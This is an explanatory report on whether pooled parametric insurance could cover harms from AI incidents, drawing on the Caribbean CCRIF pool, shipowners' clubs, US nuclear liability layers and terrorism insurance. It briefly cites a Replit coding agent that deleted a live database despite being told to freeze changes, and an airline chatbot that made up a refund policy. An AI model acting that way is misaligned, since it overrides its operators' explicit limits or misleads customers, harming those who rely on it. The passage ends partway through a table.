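# Could pooled parametric insurance cover harms from AI incidents?

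## What pooled and parametric insurance are, and what AI would ask of them

Parametric insurance pays a pre-agreed sum when a measured event passes a threshold, regardless of how much the policyholder lost. A government might buy a policy that pays $10 million if a hurricane's winds reach a certain speed over its capital, and it would receive that sum whether the storm caused $5 million or $50 million in damage. Caribbean governments set up the first shared fund for such cover in 2007, and insurers and public bodies have since tried the idea on drought, pandemics and computer failures. Could it also pay for harm when an AI system fails or somebody misuses one?

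The question matters because insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies (Insurance Journal, 2026) while the largest plausible losses are growing. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or nearly does. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they call the data noisy. But the worst cases have become more severe, from an airline chatbot that made up a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Rare, large losses are harder to insure than frequent, small ones with the same yearly average, because the insurer has to hold enough capital for the worst year. Trout works for a company that sells AI cover and would benefit from a bigger market, but the insurers now withdrawing seem to read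 the trend similarly.

### Two policies against the same storm

Suppose a seaside hotel buys two policies. The first is indemnity insurance, which pays for losses the policyholder proves after the event. It has a $10 million limit and a $500,000 deductible, the part of any loss that the hotel bears itself. When a hurricane hits, the hotel files a claim, a loss adjuster inspects the damage, and the insurer pays the agreed repair cost minus the deductible, often months later.

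The other policy is parametric. Its trigger, the measured condition that releases a payout, is the wind speed at the nearest official weather station. The hotel gets $4 million if sustained wind there reaches 111 miles an hour and $10 million if it reaches 130. An independent party checks the station's record, and if the wind reached a threshold, the insurer pays the fixed sum without anyone needing to visit the building. Collins (2026) says in *Parametric Coverage*, a presentation for a US insurers' association, that the hotel may still have to show that it lost something, because regulators could otherwise treat the contract as a financial derivative.

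With invented figures, the pair would respond to three different storms like this:

| | Wind at the station | Damage to the hotel | Indemnity policy pays | Parametric policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm A | 120 mph | $6.0 million | $5.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Storm B | 115 mph | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Storm C | 105 mph | $5.0 million | $4.5 million | nothing |

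Storm B leaves the parametric buyer $3 million ahead. Storm C moves slowly and floods the ground floor, but the station records lighter wind, so the parametric buyer gets nothing. Basis risk is the chance that the payout does not match the loss, in either direction. A shortfall like the one in storm C can force a hotel to close.

In return, the hotel gets its money quickly and knows the sum in advance. The World Bank's *Sovereign Climate and Disaster Risk Pooling* (2017) reports that the government of Vanuatu received almost $2 million, eight times its emergency budget, seven days after Cyclone Pam made landfall in March 2015. The insurer also benefits because a fixed sum caps what it can owe.

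A modelled-loss trigger, which bases the payout on the loss that an agreed computer model calculates from measurements of the event, can reduce basis risk. In policies from CCRIF (2025), the Caribbean pool, the model combines outside data on a storm with data on the country's assets and their vulnerability, and the payout depends on the loss it calculates. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), a study of German windstorm, describes such triggers as carrying less basis risk than a plain wind-speed trigger and less moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care because they have cover, than indemnity insurance. The model can still be wrong, and the policyholder must accept a payout based on its result even then.

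### Pools, layers and catastrophe bonds

A single insurer could sell the hotel either policy. A risk pool is a separate idea, in which members pay into one fund that covers the losses of any of them. Pools and parametric triggers are often combined, but each can exist without the other. Mexico's disaster fund acted as a national pool and paid for actual damage to public infrastructure. In 2019 the company Jumpstart began selling individual households on the US West Coast up to $10,000 of earthquake cover that pays out based on US Geological Survey readings.

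Pooling works when the members' disasters fall in different years. If a pool has twenty members, each with a 5% chance in any year of a $10 million payout, it will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the members' disasters are independent, $40 million in reserves will cover the payouts in all but about one year in 390. If a single storm always hits all twenty, the average is the same, but the pool will owe $200 million about one year in twenty and nothing in the others. Insurers call this accumulation risk, meaning that one cause can produce claims on many policies at once.

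To survive such a year, a pool passes the excess on to others in layers. Each layer has an attachment point, the loss or event size at which payment starts, and an exhaustion point, the size at which payment reaches its maximum. The pool of twenty might pay the first $40 million itself and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for the layer from $40 million to $120 million. If the members' claims came to $100 million, the reinsurers would pay $60 million, and if the claims came to $200 million, they would pay the full $80 million.

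The last $80 million could come from a catastrophe bond. Investors put their principal into a trust and collect interest above the market rate. If a defined disaster occurs before the bond matures, some or all of the principal goes to the insured party. Otherwise, the investors get it back. The pool pays extra for this arrangement, but the money is in the trust from the start, so the payout doesn't depend on anyone's finances after a catastrophe. A government may offer a backstop, a promise to pay losses above the highest private layer.

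Expected loss is the average yearly payout as a share of the sum insured. It is 5% for each member of the imaginary pool. The pricing multiple is the price of cover divided by its expected loss. A member that pays $1 million a year for $10 million of cover pays 10% of the sum insured, which is a multiple of two. The multiple tends to rise when sellers doubt the estimate of expected loss, or when they have to set aside a lot of capital for one very bad year.

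### Whose loss, and who would buy

The losses described so far fall on the policyholder, and first-party cover pays for them. Liability insurance is indemnity cover for what the policyholder legally owes to others it has harmed. Trout and colleagues give AI examples of both. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, which is a first-party loss for the business that relied on it. Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund that the airline's rules did not allow, and the airline had to honour it, which is a liability.

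Parametric cover suits first-party losses better than liability. A wind reading settles a claim within days, whereas liability depends on who was at fault, which a court may take years to decide. A company could still buy a policy that pays it cash after a measured incident and spend the money on lawyers or settlements, but the amount would not depend on what a court later awards.

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, would mostly buy insurance against lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring a few such companies to carry liability cover for specific catastrophes, or encouraging them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Firms that use AI face first-party losses as well as liability, and their contracts with developers leave the users with much of the liability. CSIS's *The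 Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims.

Other possible buyers may never have used the AI system that harms them. A hospital could lose its records to criminals who used an AI model to break in, so it might want first-party cover even if it runs no AI itself. A state might want money quickly for emergency relief after an AI incident, as small island states do after a hurricane.

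Which of these parties buys the policy matters, because the payout goes to the policyholder. If a developer buys parametric cover, the developer receives the money, and the people harmed still have to sue for compensation. A contract can avoid this problem. The Caribbean pool's fisheries policy, for instance, requires each government to list in advance the fishers and fish vendors who will receive the money. Such a list is easier to make when the likely victims are a known group in a known place.

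### Five conditions

Insurers have a checklist for whether a risk is insurable, which Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re set out in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to six tests.

 The losses happen by chance, the insurer can estimate how likely and how large they are, they are independent of one another, the largest possible loss has a bound, the premium suits both sides, and nobody causes the loss on purpose. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, marked generative AI against Berliner's longer list of nine. CSIS reports three outright failures: the maximum possible loss, the average size of a loss, and the gap between what the insured knows and what the insurer can see. (Its summary has loss frequency in place of average size.)

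A parametric contract partly addresses all three. The pre-agreed sum caps what the insurer can owe on each policy and fixes the size of the payment in advance, and an insurer that pays when the wind reaches a set speed has little need to inspect the policyholder's affairs. But some of the difficulty passes to the policyholder, who bears any loss above the fixed sum, and the trigger has to replace some of a loss adjuster's work. Pooled parametric cover therefore depends on five conditions of its own, which storms meet fairly well.

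An outside party can measure the event that triggers a parametric payout. Weather agencies record wind for their own purposes and have no stake in the payout, so the insurer and the policyholder have little room to dispute whether a storm passed the threshold. This matters for AI because the detailed records of a failure are usually in the logs of the company that built or ran the system.

To price a parametric policy, someone has to be able to model how often the event will happen, because the price depends on the expected loss. Members of the Caribbean pool choose their attachment points by return period, so a five-year attachment point is a loss with a 20% chance of being exceeded in any year. A long record helps, but insurers have managed without one. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers were rating accidents accurately by the 1970s on very little data, with engineers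 inspecting the plants. AI poses a different problem, because the past is a poor guide when capabilities change quickly. The length of task that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months.

An insurance pool can work if its members' losses do not all arrive in the same year. Even if they do, the pool can still work provided that reinsurers and bond investors hold enough unrelated risks to absorb the excess, at a price the members can afford. This matters for AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

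With parametric hurricane insurance, a hotel cannot cause the event that triggers the payout. The cover also rewards care, because a hotel that fits storm shutters receives the same sum and keeps what it saves on repairs. This holds only while the insured cannot influence the trigger. An AI developer could influence it, because the developer decides how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it, and might also be responsible for reporting incidents.

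A parametric payout needs to track the loss reasonably closely. Wind speed correlates well, though imperfectly, with storm damage, and a modelled-loss trigger can bring the payout closer to the actual loss. AI losses have ranged from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so a trigger that registers only that a system failed would be a poor guide to the size of the loss.

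## Liability pools for ships, reactors and terrorism, 1855 to 2002

Insurers had pooled money for harms that people cause long before the Caribbean pool of 2007, which was new because it paid on a measured event. British shipowners began covering one another's liabilities in 1855, American insurers pooled their money to cover reactors in the 1950s, and in 2002 Congress put federal money behind terrorism insurance. All of these schemes pay on assessed claims, and assessment takes time. Vanuatu received its cyclone money in seven days. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, insurers made their main liability payment in February 1981, according to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the US nuclear regulator.

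### Shipowners who insure one another

The British Merchant Shipping Act of 1854 exposed shipowners to claims for injuries to crew and passengers and for damage to other people's property. Marine insurers did not want such large and unpredictable risks, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), which proposes similar pools for AI. The owners therefore formed mutual insurers. The first, the Shipowners' Mutual Protection Society, opened in 1855. Its successors are known as protection and indemnity clubs.

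A club has no outside shareholders, so its members cover the losses in a bad year. Each owner pays an advance call at the start of the policy year, based on the tonnage and type of its ships and on its claims record. If the year's claims are higher than expected, the club can levy a supplementary call, usually a percentage of the advance call. An owner that paid $1 million in advance would owe another $200,000 under a 20% supplementary call, even if none of its own ships had an accident. An owner that leaves the club may have to pay a release call towards unsettled claims from its years of membership.

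Members therefore have a reason to care who else is in the club. Shipowners sit on the boards and hire professional managers. To be covered, members must train their crews and follow safety and environmental rules. The clubs can charge careless owners more or refuse to cover them.

Twelve of the clubs, which together insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, also share any claim above $10 million with one another. They jointly buy reinsurance that reaches $3.1 billion for a single claim in 2025–26, and beyond that they have promised one another further contributions, up to about $9 billion. It helps that the largest claims rarely arrive together, since a collision in one ocean does not make a collision in another more likely.

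### The layers behind every US reactor

Nuclear power was harder to insure. In the mid-1950s reactor owners wanted $50 million or more of liability cover, but domestic and foreign insurers together could offer perhaps $20 million on any one risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that utilities largely refused to build without affordable insurance. Insurers responded by pooling their capacity, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited an operator's liability for an accident to $560 million. Private insurers covered $60 million of that and the government the other $500 million, according to the economist William Wood in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*.

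Congress later replaced the federal money with a charge on reactor operators. The owner of each reactor site now buys $500 million of private liability insurance, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers, sells this coverage.

If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, operators pay an equal share of the excess for each power reactor of 100 megawatts or more, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments retrospective premiums, because operators owe them only after an accident, and puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer of coverage comes to about $15 billion, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

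If an accident caused $3 billion of damage to the public, ANI would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would split the other $2.5 billion, paying about $26 million per reactor, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. Because $2.5 billion is more than 15% of the second layer, a federal court would have to approve the order of payments beforehand.

If the court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each reactor can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million, which raises the total to a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more relief. The law names no sum, so this is a weaker promise than the one the government made in 1957.

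The second layer works like the shipowners' supplementary call, and it costs operators almost nothing in a year without a serious accident. Its weakness is that a serious accident can cut the operators' income just when they have to pay for it. Chernick and colleagues note that the number of US reactors in operation dropped considerably for a period after Three Mile Island.

### Strict, channelled and capped liability

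Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, credits the legal rules as well as money with making reactors insurable, and recommends the same rules for AI developers.

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer loses a defence, but it spends less on litigation and can more easily predict what it will owe, because the outcome no longer depends on a jury's view of the operator's conduct.

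Channelling places the whole liability on one party. Without it, people harmed by a reactor accident could sue the operator, manufacturer, builder and parts suppliers, each with its own policy. The same few insurers might have sold several of those policies, which would add to their accumulation risk. If one party is liable for everything, insurers can put their full capacity behind one policy and know the most they can lose. US law achieves the same result through insurance, by having the operator's policy cover whoever is liable. The Paris Convention, which many European countries have joined, makes the operator alone liable in law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the Convention's minimum layers of cover as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

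A cap on liability keeps premiums affordable, but victims may go uncompensated above it, and it seems to invite carelessness. Trout answers that liability is always limited in practice, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. A cap set well above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to that level, makes more money available to victims than unlimited liability would. The argument depends on keeping the cap high. At the time of Three Mile Island, the nuclear limit was still $560 million, and Wood complained that inflation had been shrinking it for 23 years while reactors and the populations near them grew.

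### How well did the insurers know the odds?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the main evidence for Trout's view that nuclear insurers rated accident risk accurately is that their premiums implied about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated one core meltdown every 20,000 reactor-years. By early 1981, US commercial reactors had run for a little over 500 reactor-years and one core, at Three Mile Island, had partly melted, so the insurers' estimate looks far more accurate.

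But Chernick and colleagues derived the 1-in-400 figure from premiums in 1981, by which time insurers had already seen the accident. The figure is therefore not evidence that insurers would have priced an accident correctly beforehand. The study also gives a wide range, from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

A fairer test uses premiums from 1973, which Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, analysed for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island. Above $40 million of cover, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each further $1 million. Denenberg assumed that 42% of this went on expenses, leaving $580 for claims, so the insurers would break even if a loss that large occurred about once in 1,700 reactor-years. They charged more for lower layers of cover, where claims were more likely. They later settled damage claims from the Three Mile Island accident for $25 million, and the 1973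 premiums implied that an accident that costly would occur once in 1,060 reactor-years.

The accident came after about 500 reactor-years. By Wood's calculation, the insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of two and the Reactor Safety Study, which implied a 1 in 33,000 chance per reactor-year of an accident that costly, by a factor of 66. Congress, however, had designed the 1957 law on the assumption that the insurers were too cautious.

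One accident is weak evidence, and the method relies on generous assumptions. Wood points out that it treats insurers as earning no excess profit and charging nothing extra for bearing an unusual risk. Chernick and colleagues declined to use Denenberg's approach. Operators had to buy all the cover on offer, so the way insurers divided the price among its layers may have had little to do with the risk in each. And in 1973 the insurers would not sell more than $95 million of cover at any price, so their premiums don't show how likely they thought a much larger loss was.

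Later reviews do not settle whether the insurers were more accurate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1992 memo to the NRC's chairman as showing that they were. The memo (Taylor 1992, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*) never mentions insurers, and it warns that the absolute frequency "has large uncertainties". A study of reactor events between 1969 and 1979, which the NRC (1982) circulated to its licensing boards, gives better support. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, a range that includes the insurers' 1 in 400. The nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), reviewed the study and called its estimate thirty times too high, as the NRC (1983) reports. INPO's figure was lower partly because it counted the expected benefit of repairs made since the accident.

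The insurers were more accurate than the best-known official estimate, probably by a wide margin, but only for losses small enough for them to cover. They have stayed cautious about larger losses. After inflation, ANI's maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957.

### The utilities' own mutual

Liability insurance does not cover a utility's cost of buying electricity elsewhere after it loses a reactor. Utilities formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover that cost. Under its early terms, NEIL paid nothing for the first six months of an outage, then a prescribed weekly sum for up to two years, to a maximum of $156 million per reactor. This was close to parametric cover because the payment depended on the length of the outage, not on the utility's actual power bill. But someone still had to establish that an insured accident had caused the outage, and the policy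 excluded windstorms and government orders to shut down.

The owner of a single reactor paid about $1.5 million a year. After heavy losses, NEIL could call for up to five times the annual premium in addition, so that owner could owe about $7.5 million more for other members' losses. In return, members got cover with lower running costs. Chernick and colleagues put expenses at 15% of premiums for the mutuals and 30% for the commercial pool. They also saw no reason for a mutual to charge extra for bearing risk, since the insurers and the insured are the same companies.

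Trout explains how NEIL's members monitor one another. They must join INPO, which inspects plants and shares good practices among them. INPO normally keeps its findings private, but in one case, after a utility's managers ignored its warnings, it went to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The liability insurers also inspect plants. ANI's engineers visit each site and can add a surcharge to its premium, and the surcharges correlate with the NRC's reports and with INPO's safety index, which is usually confidential. This monitoring is probably the most useful part of the nuclear precedent for insurers without a claims record.

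### Terrorism after 11 September 2001

Nuclear insurers knew an accident could be catastrophic and limited the cover in every policy. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the worst single accident in 1980 would have cost US insurers $230 million after foreign reinsurance, about 4% of the annual profits of the large insurers they studied. Insurers had hardly thought about terrorism, however, and included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

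The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of this, which made the attacks the costliest event in the industry's history at the time. With their capital depleted, insurers and reinsurers excluded terrorism from new policies or raised prices steeply. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues say the collapse of the terrorism insurance market halted construction and grounded aircraft.

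Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The law requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, which customers may decline, and in exchange the government shares the largest losses. An attack counts only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as terrorism. Each insurer pays its own claims up to a deductible, now 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business covered by the law. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, provided the industry's total passes $200 million, and its obligation ends when losses in a year reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would bear $300 million and receive $400 million.

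Certification only slightly resembles a parametric trigger, because an official decides whether to grant it and it releases money only for losses that insurers have already assessed and paid. The Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so the scheme paid nothing for it.

The government charges insurers no premium for this protection, though it can recover money later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. This creates moral hazard, because an insurer whose customers are all in Lower Manhattan pays no more for federal cover than one whose customers are spread across the country. Insurers therefore have less reason to spread their risks than if they had to buy reinsurance at a market price. The government's original nuclear indemnity had a similar flaw. According to Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), the fee depended on a plant's maximum power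 output, so an operator that ran its plant more safely paid no less.

Trout leaves room for government involvement. Few governments could refuse to help after a catastrophe, and companies know this, so moral hazard exists even without a formal scheme. A backstop that makes insurers pay first may reduce it, and one that also charged for risk would reduce it more.

Congress wrote the 2002 law to last three years, but has since extended the programme repeatedly and raised the insurers' share of losses. The 2019 renewal runs to the end of 2027.

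## The Caribbean pool and the price of losses that arrive together, from 2004

The Caribbean pool grew out of a government's need for cash before anyone could assess its losses, whereas the nuclear and terrorism schemes divide up losses already assessed. Hurricane Ivan struck Grenada on 7 September 2004 and did more than $800 million of damage, about twice the country's annual GDP. The Cayman Islands lost a similar share of GDP, and losses across the region passed $6 billion, according to the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF).

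The World Bank's *The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility* (2008) reports that Grenada's revenue fell short by about 5% of GDP between September and December, just as the bills for relief and cleanup came in, and the government struggled to pay its staff. Donors pledged large sums but earmarked most of the money for reconstruction projects over the next two years. The government raised the retail price of fuel by about 45%, put a special levy on incomes above $375 a month, and proposed to restructure more than 85% of its commercial debt.

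After a hurricane, a larger country can tax its undamaged regions and can usually borrow, but a small island can do little of either. Caribbean governments also could not easily buy insurance on their own, because an insurer would have had to build a hurricane model for each island and could not recover the cost from one small government's premium.

The heads of government of the Caribbean Community, the regional bloc, asked the World Bank for help. Japan paid for two years of preparatory studies, and on 1 June 2007 sixteen governments began their first year of cover from CCRIF. Canada, the European Union, the World Bank, the United Kingdom, France, Ireland, Bermuda and the Caribbean Development Bank put up the starting capital through a trust fund, and the members added one-off joining fees. A separate trust owns the company on the members' behalf. If CCRIF closed, the members would share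 whatever was left, but they are not liable if it defaults. Members of the shipowners' clubs and the reactor operators' second layer, by contrast, may have to pay more after a disaster.

### How a policy pays

After a hurricane, CCRIF takes the storm's track and strength from the US National Hurricane Center, and its computer model calculates the wind and storm surge in each square kilometre of the country. CCRIF has estimated the value of the buildings and other assets in each square from satellite, economic and population data, because most members had never collected the information. A damage curve for each type of asset converts wind speed into a damage ratio, which is the cost of repair as a share of the cost of replacement. If a square contains $10 million of wooden houses and the wind there implies a ratio of 8%, the modelled loss for that square is $800,000. The sum over all the squares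 is the country's modelled loss. CCRIF fixes the asset values and damage curves before the storm.

Each government chooses an attachment point and an exhaustion point, usually as return periods. In the 2014–15 policy year, for example, members' attachment points for hurricanes ranged from a 1-in-10-year to a 1-in-30-year loss, according to CCRIF, and the policy converted these into dollars. The government also chooses a ceding percentage, which is the share of the loss between the two points that it passes to the pool. The payout is

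ceding percentage × (modelled loss − attachment point)

and it stops rising once the modelled loss reaches the exhaustion point.

Suppose a government picks an attachment point of $50 million, an exhaustion point of $250 million and a ceding percentage of 20%. The most it can receive in a year is 20% of the $200 million between those points, or $40 million. If a storm causes a modelled loss of $130 million, which is $80 million above the attachment point, the government receives $16 million. It gets nothing for a modelled loss of $45 million, and $40 million for one of $400 million. If a storm with a modelled loss of $250 million followed the $130 million one in the same year, the formula would give another $40 million, but the government would receive only the $24 million left in its cover for the year. CCRIF sells an add-on that restores a policy after a storm has used it up.

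CCRIF pays within 14 days, but the accuracy of the payout depends on its model. After Hurricane Tomas in October 2010, it paid Barbados about $8.6 million and Saint Lucia $3.2 million, and the gap caused complaints. Most of Saint Lucia's damage came from heavy rain and landslides, while the hurricane policies counted only wind and storm surge. The two governments had also bought different amounts of cover. CCRIF has offered separate rainfall policies since 2013 and has added other remedies for missed payouts.

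CCRIF compares its policies to business interruption insurance, which keeps a firm going while it is closed, and never meant them to pay for rebuilding a country. CCRIF (2013) considered cover for 20–25% of a government's exposure adequate, and found that most members bought what they could afford. A higher ceding percentage raises the premium, so a finance ministry with a tight budget ends up with a small payout.

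### What goes into the price

A premium has to cover expected losses, the cost of capital and running costs, according to *Increasing countries’ financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling* (Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues, 2023). CCRIF estimates expected losses by simulating 1,000 years of hurricanes and 10,000 years of earthquakes, based on Atlantic hurricane records that go back to the 1870s and earthquake records that go back to the sixteenth century. Each member then pays according to its own risk, so no member subsidises another. Grenada, for example, lies south of the main hurricane belt and pays less than Antigua for the same cover.

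The cost of capital is harder to see, and it depends on whether losses arrive together. Suppose a pool has ten members, each with a 5% chance every year of losing 100. Each has an expected annual loss of 5, so the pool pays out 50 in an average year, whether or not their losses coincide. Suppose the pool also aims to hold enough money to pay every claim in all but the worst year in 200.

If the losses are independent, the chance that exactly *k* members are hit in a year is the binomial probability C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10−*k*). No members have a loss in about 60% of years, one does in 32%, two do in 7.5% and three do in 1%. With 200, the pool would run out about one year in 87, which is too often, so it needs 300, with which it would run out about one year in 970.

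If the losses always coincide, the pool owes nothing in 95% of years and 1,000 in the other 5%. It needs a reserve of 1,000, the same total the ten members would need if each kept its own reserve of 100.

Whoever supplies this money could have invested it elsewhere, so suppose they want 6% a year on top of what it earns in safe bonds. Suppose also that running the pool costs 2 a year.

| | Losses independent | Losses always coincide |
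|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | 50 | 50 |
| Money needed for the worst year in 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of that money at 6% | 18 | 60 |
| Running costs | 2 | 2 |
| Total premiums | 70 | 112 |
| Premium per member | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Pricing multiple | 1.4 | 2.24 |

When losses coincide, the premium is 60% higher, even though the average claim is the same. Members of the pool in the right-hand column save nothing on capital by pooling.

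The example assumes that every loss is the same size, that everybody knows the chance is 5%, and that nobody buys reinsurance. It treats the whole 300 or 1,000 as outside money, although premiums would pay some of the claims. It also uses 6% in both columns, but investors would probably want more if they could lose everything in a single year.

Caribbean hurricanes fall somewhere between the two columns, and the record suggests that they are closer to the left. The World Bank found that no Caribbean country suffered significant storm losses in 13 of the 27 years from 1979 to 2005. A single storm damaged one small island state in eight of those years, and several storms did serious damage in the other six. The Bank calculated that pooling cut the capital needed for a 1-in-200-year loss by 78% for hurricanes and 59% for earthquakes, compared with the countries covering it separately. The equivalent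 figure for the ten independent members is 70%.

### Are the premiums really lower?

CCRIF says that its members pay 35–50% less than they would if each approached the reinsurance market alone. In the example, moving from the right-hand column to the left saves 37.5%, so diversification alone could plausibly produce a discount of that size. *Global risk pooling mitigates financial risk from drought in hydropower-dependent countries* (Cuppari, Pavelsky and Characklis, 2026) also cites savings of 27–65% from the existing regional pools, which is consistent with CCRIF's claim.

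But diversification is only one reason why CCRIF is cheap. Donors gave it capital without expecting a return, and as a non-profit company it adds no profit margin to its premiums. If donors gave the ten imaginary members their 300 outright, the total premium would fall from 70 to 52, and each member would pay 54% less than in the right-hand column. CCRIF's figure combines the two effects. It is also the pool's own estimate, and nobody can check it directly because members do not buy the same cover twice. Running costs are less than 5% of premiums, too small a part of the price for savings on them to explain much of the discount.

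A pool for AI companies or their customers would get free capital only if a government or a foundation chose to supply it.

### What the pool keeps and what it reinsures

In its first year CCRIF expected to pay out $7.8 million on average, and it arranged to be able to pay up to $120 million. It kept the first $10 million of claims itself and expected claims to exceed that amount about one year in five. Reinsurers, led by Munich Re, took the next $40 million in two layers. They also covered $50 million of the final $70 million layer. The other $20 million came from a catastrophe swap, in which one side pays a regular premium and the other pays a set amount if a defined disaster happens. CCRIF made the swap with the World Bank, which passed the risk on to Munich Re through an identical contract.

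CCRIF paid less than twice the average payout it expected from the reinsurance and the swap combined. Prices are not always this low. After the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons, the price of some layers of Caribbean cover at least doubled.

The pool's managers must decide how much risk to keep and how much to reinsure. Reinsuring nearly everything makes the pool very safe, but it uses up the premiums that could build reserves. If the pool keeps more risk, it can grow and charge steadier prices, but it may fail in a bad year. CCRIF aims to survive a 1-in-1,000-year run of claims. According to CCRIF, claims would exceed that level only if several of the region's larger economies, such as Jamaica, Barbados, Trinidad, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, all suffered massive catastrophes in the same year. The members would then share what was left in proportion to their claims. The parametric contract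 quickly settles how much each government is owed, but full payment depends on the pool having enough money.

Central American governments began to join after 2014, and CCRIF put their policies in a separate portfolio with its own capital, so huge claims in one region cannot use up the other's money. This probably made it easier to recruit new members, though it gives up some of the saving from a single reserve for both regions.

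CCRIF, which buys reinsurance, also plans to set up a regional reinsurance company by 2030 and will decide in May 2027 whether to go ahead, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *CCRIF moves to tackle Caribbean insurance crisis* (2026).

### Nineteen years of payouts

The first payouts were small. CCRIF paid Dominica $528,021 and Saint Lucia $418,976 after an earthquake near Martinique in November 2007. Hurricane Dean had damaged several islands earlier that year, but no country's modelled loss exceeded its attachment point. The bad publicity over the lack of payouts led CCRIF to hire consultants to explain the product. Haiti received $7.8 million after the earthquake that devastated its capital in January 2010.

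By November 2015 CCRIF had made 13 payouts worth $38 million in total. By April 2025 it had made 78, worth about $390 million, including some for Hurricane Beryl in 2024. The average payout was about $2.9 million up to November 2015 and about $5.4 million between then and April 2025. CCRIF has since paid Jamaica for Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025. Hayes (2026), in *CCRIF SPC to pay US$17.4m to Panama after magnitude 7.7 earthquake*, reports a further payment for an earthquake on 9 October 2026, which brings Panama's total to about $47 million. The pool has paid out well over $400 million in all.

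Membership has grown too, and by June 2024 it included 23 governments, six water and electricity companies and a turtle-conservation centre in the Cayman Islands. Cover rose from about $500 million in 2007 to $1.8 billion in the current policy year (Willard 2026, *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn*). In October 2026 the World Food Programme became a customer, buying cover for tropical cyclones (Evans 2026, *World Food Programme buys parametric tropical cyclone insurance from CCRIF*).

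Governments must tell CCRIF within six months how they spent a payout, and from these reports CCRIF estimates that about 5 million people have benefited. The figure shows little about how much better off they were. *Differential Fiscal Performances of Plausible Disaster Events*, a study of the members' public finances, found indications that insurance can soften some of the damage to a government's budget in the short run. Its damage model could not allow for the growth of towns and infrastructure, so it overstates past losses, and the result is suggestive at best. The stronger evidence is that for nineteen years the pool has paid when its contracts required it to and has stayed solvent.

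### Which countries should share a pool?

CCRIF's members joined because they were neighbours with a common problem, but neighbours are also likely to be hit by the same storm. Ciullo and colleagues asked how much better a pool could do by choosing its members for diversification alone.

The record of real hurricanes is too short to contain many 1-in-200-year losses, so the researchers generated more than 90,000 artificial storms from climate data for 1979–2019 and arranged them into 10,000 simulated years. A damage model then estimated each country's loss in each year from wind speeds, the value of assets in the storms' paths, and damage curves that other researchers had fitted to past cyclones. The model distributed asset values across the map according to night-time lights and population.

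They then measured diversification as

The diversification benefit of pooling is 1 − (the pool's average loss in its worst 0.5% of years) ÷ (the sum of the members' average losses, each taken over that member's own worst 0.5% of years).

A score of zero means that all the members have their worst years together, so pooling saves no capital. The ten imaginary members would score about 0.7 if their losses were independent. The researchers used the average loss in the worst years because a test based only on whether the pool survives 199 years in 200 can miss very large losses. Suppose an event that hits all ten members at once happens once in 250 years. The pool could hold 300, pass the test, and owe 1,000 when the event came.

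Finally, the researchers used an algorithm to search for the smallest group of countries that reached the highest score. They ran it on four regions and on the two existing pools that cover cyclones, CCRIF and its Pacific counterpart.

| | Current members | With the best additions from the region | With the best additions worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
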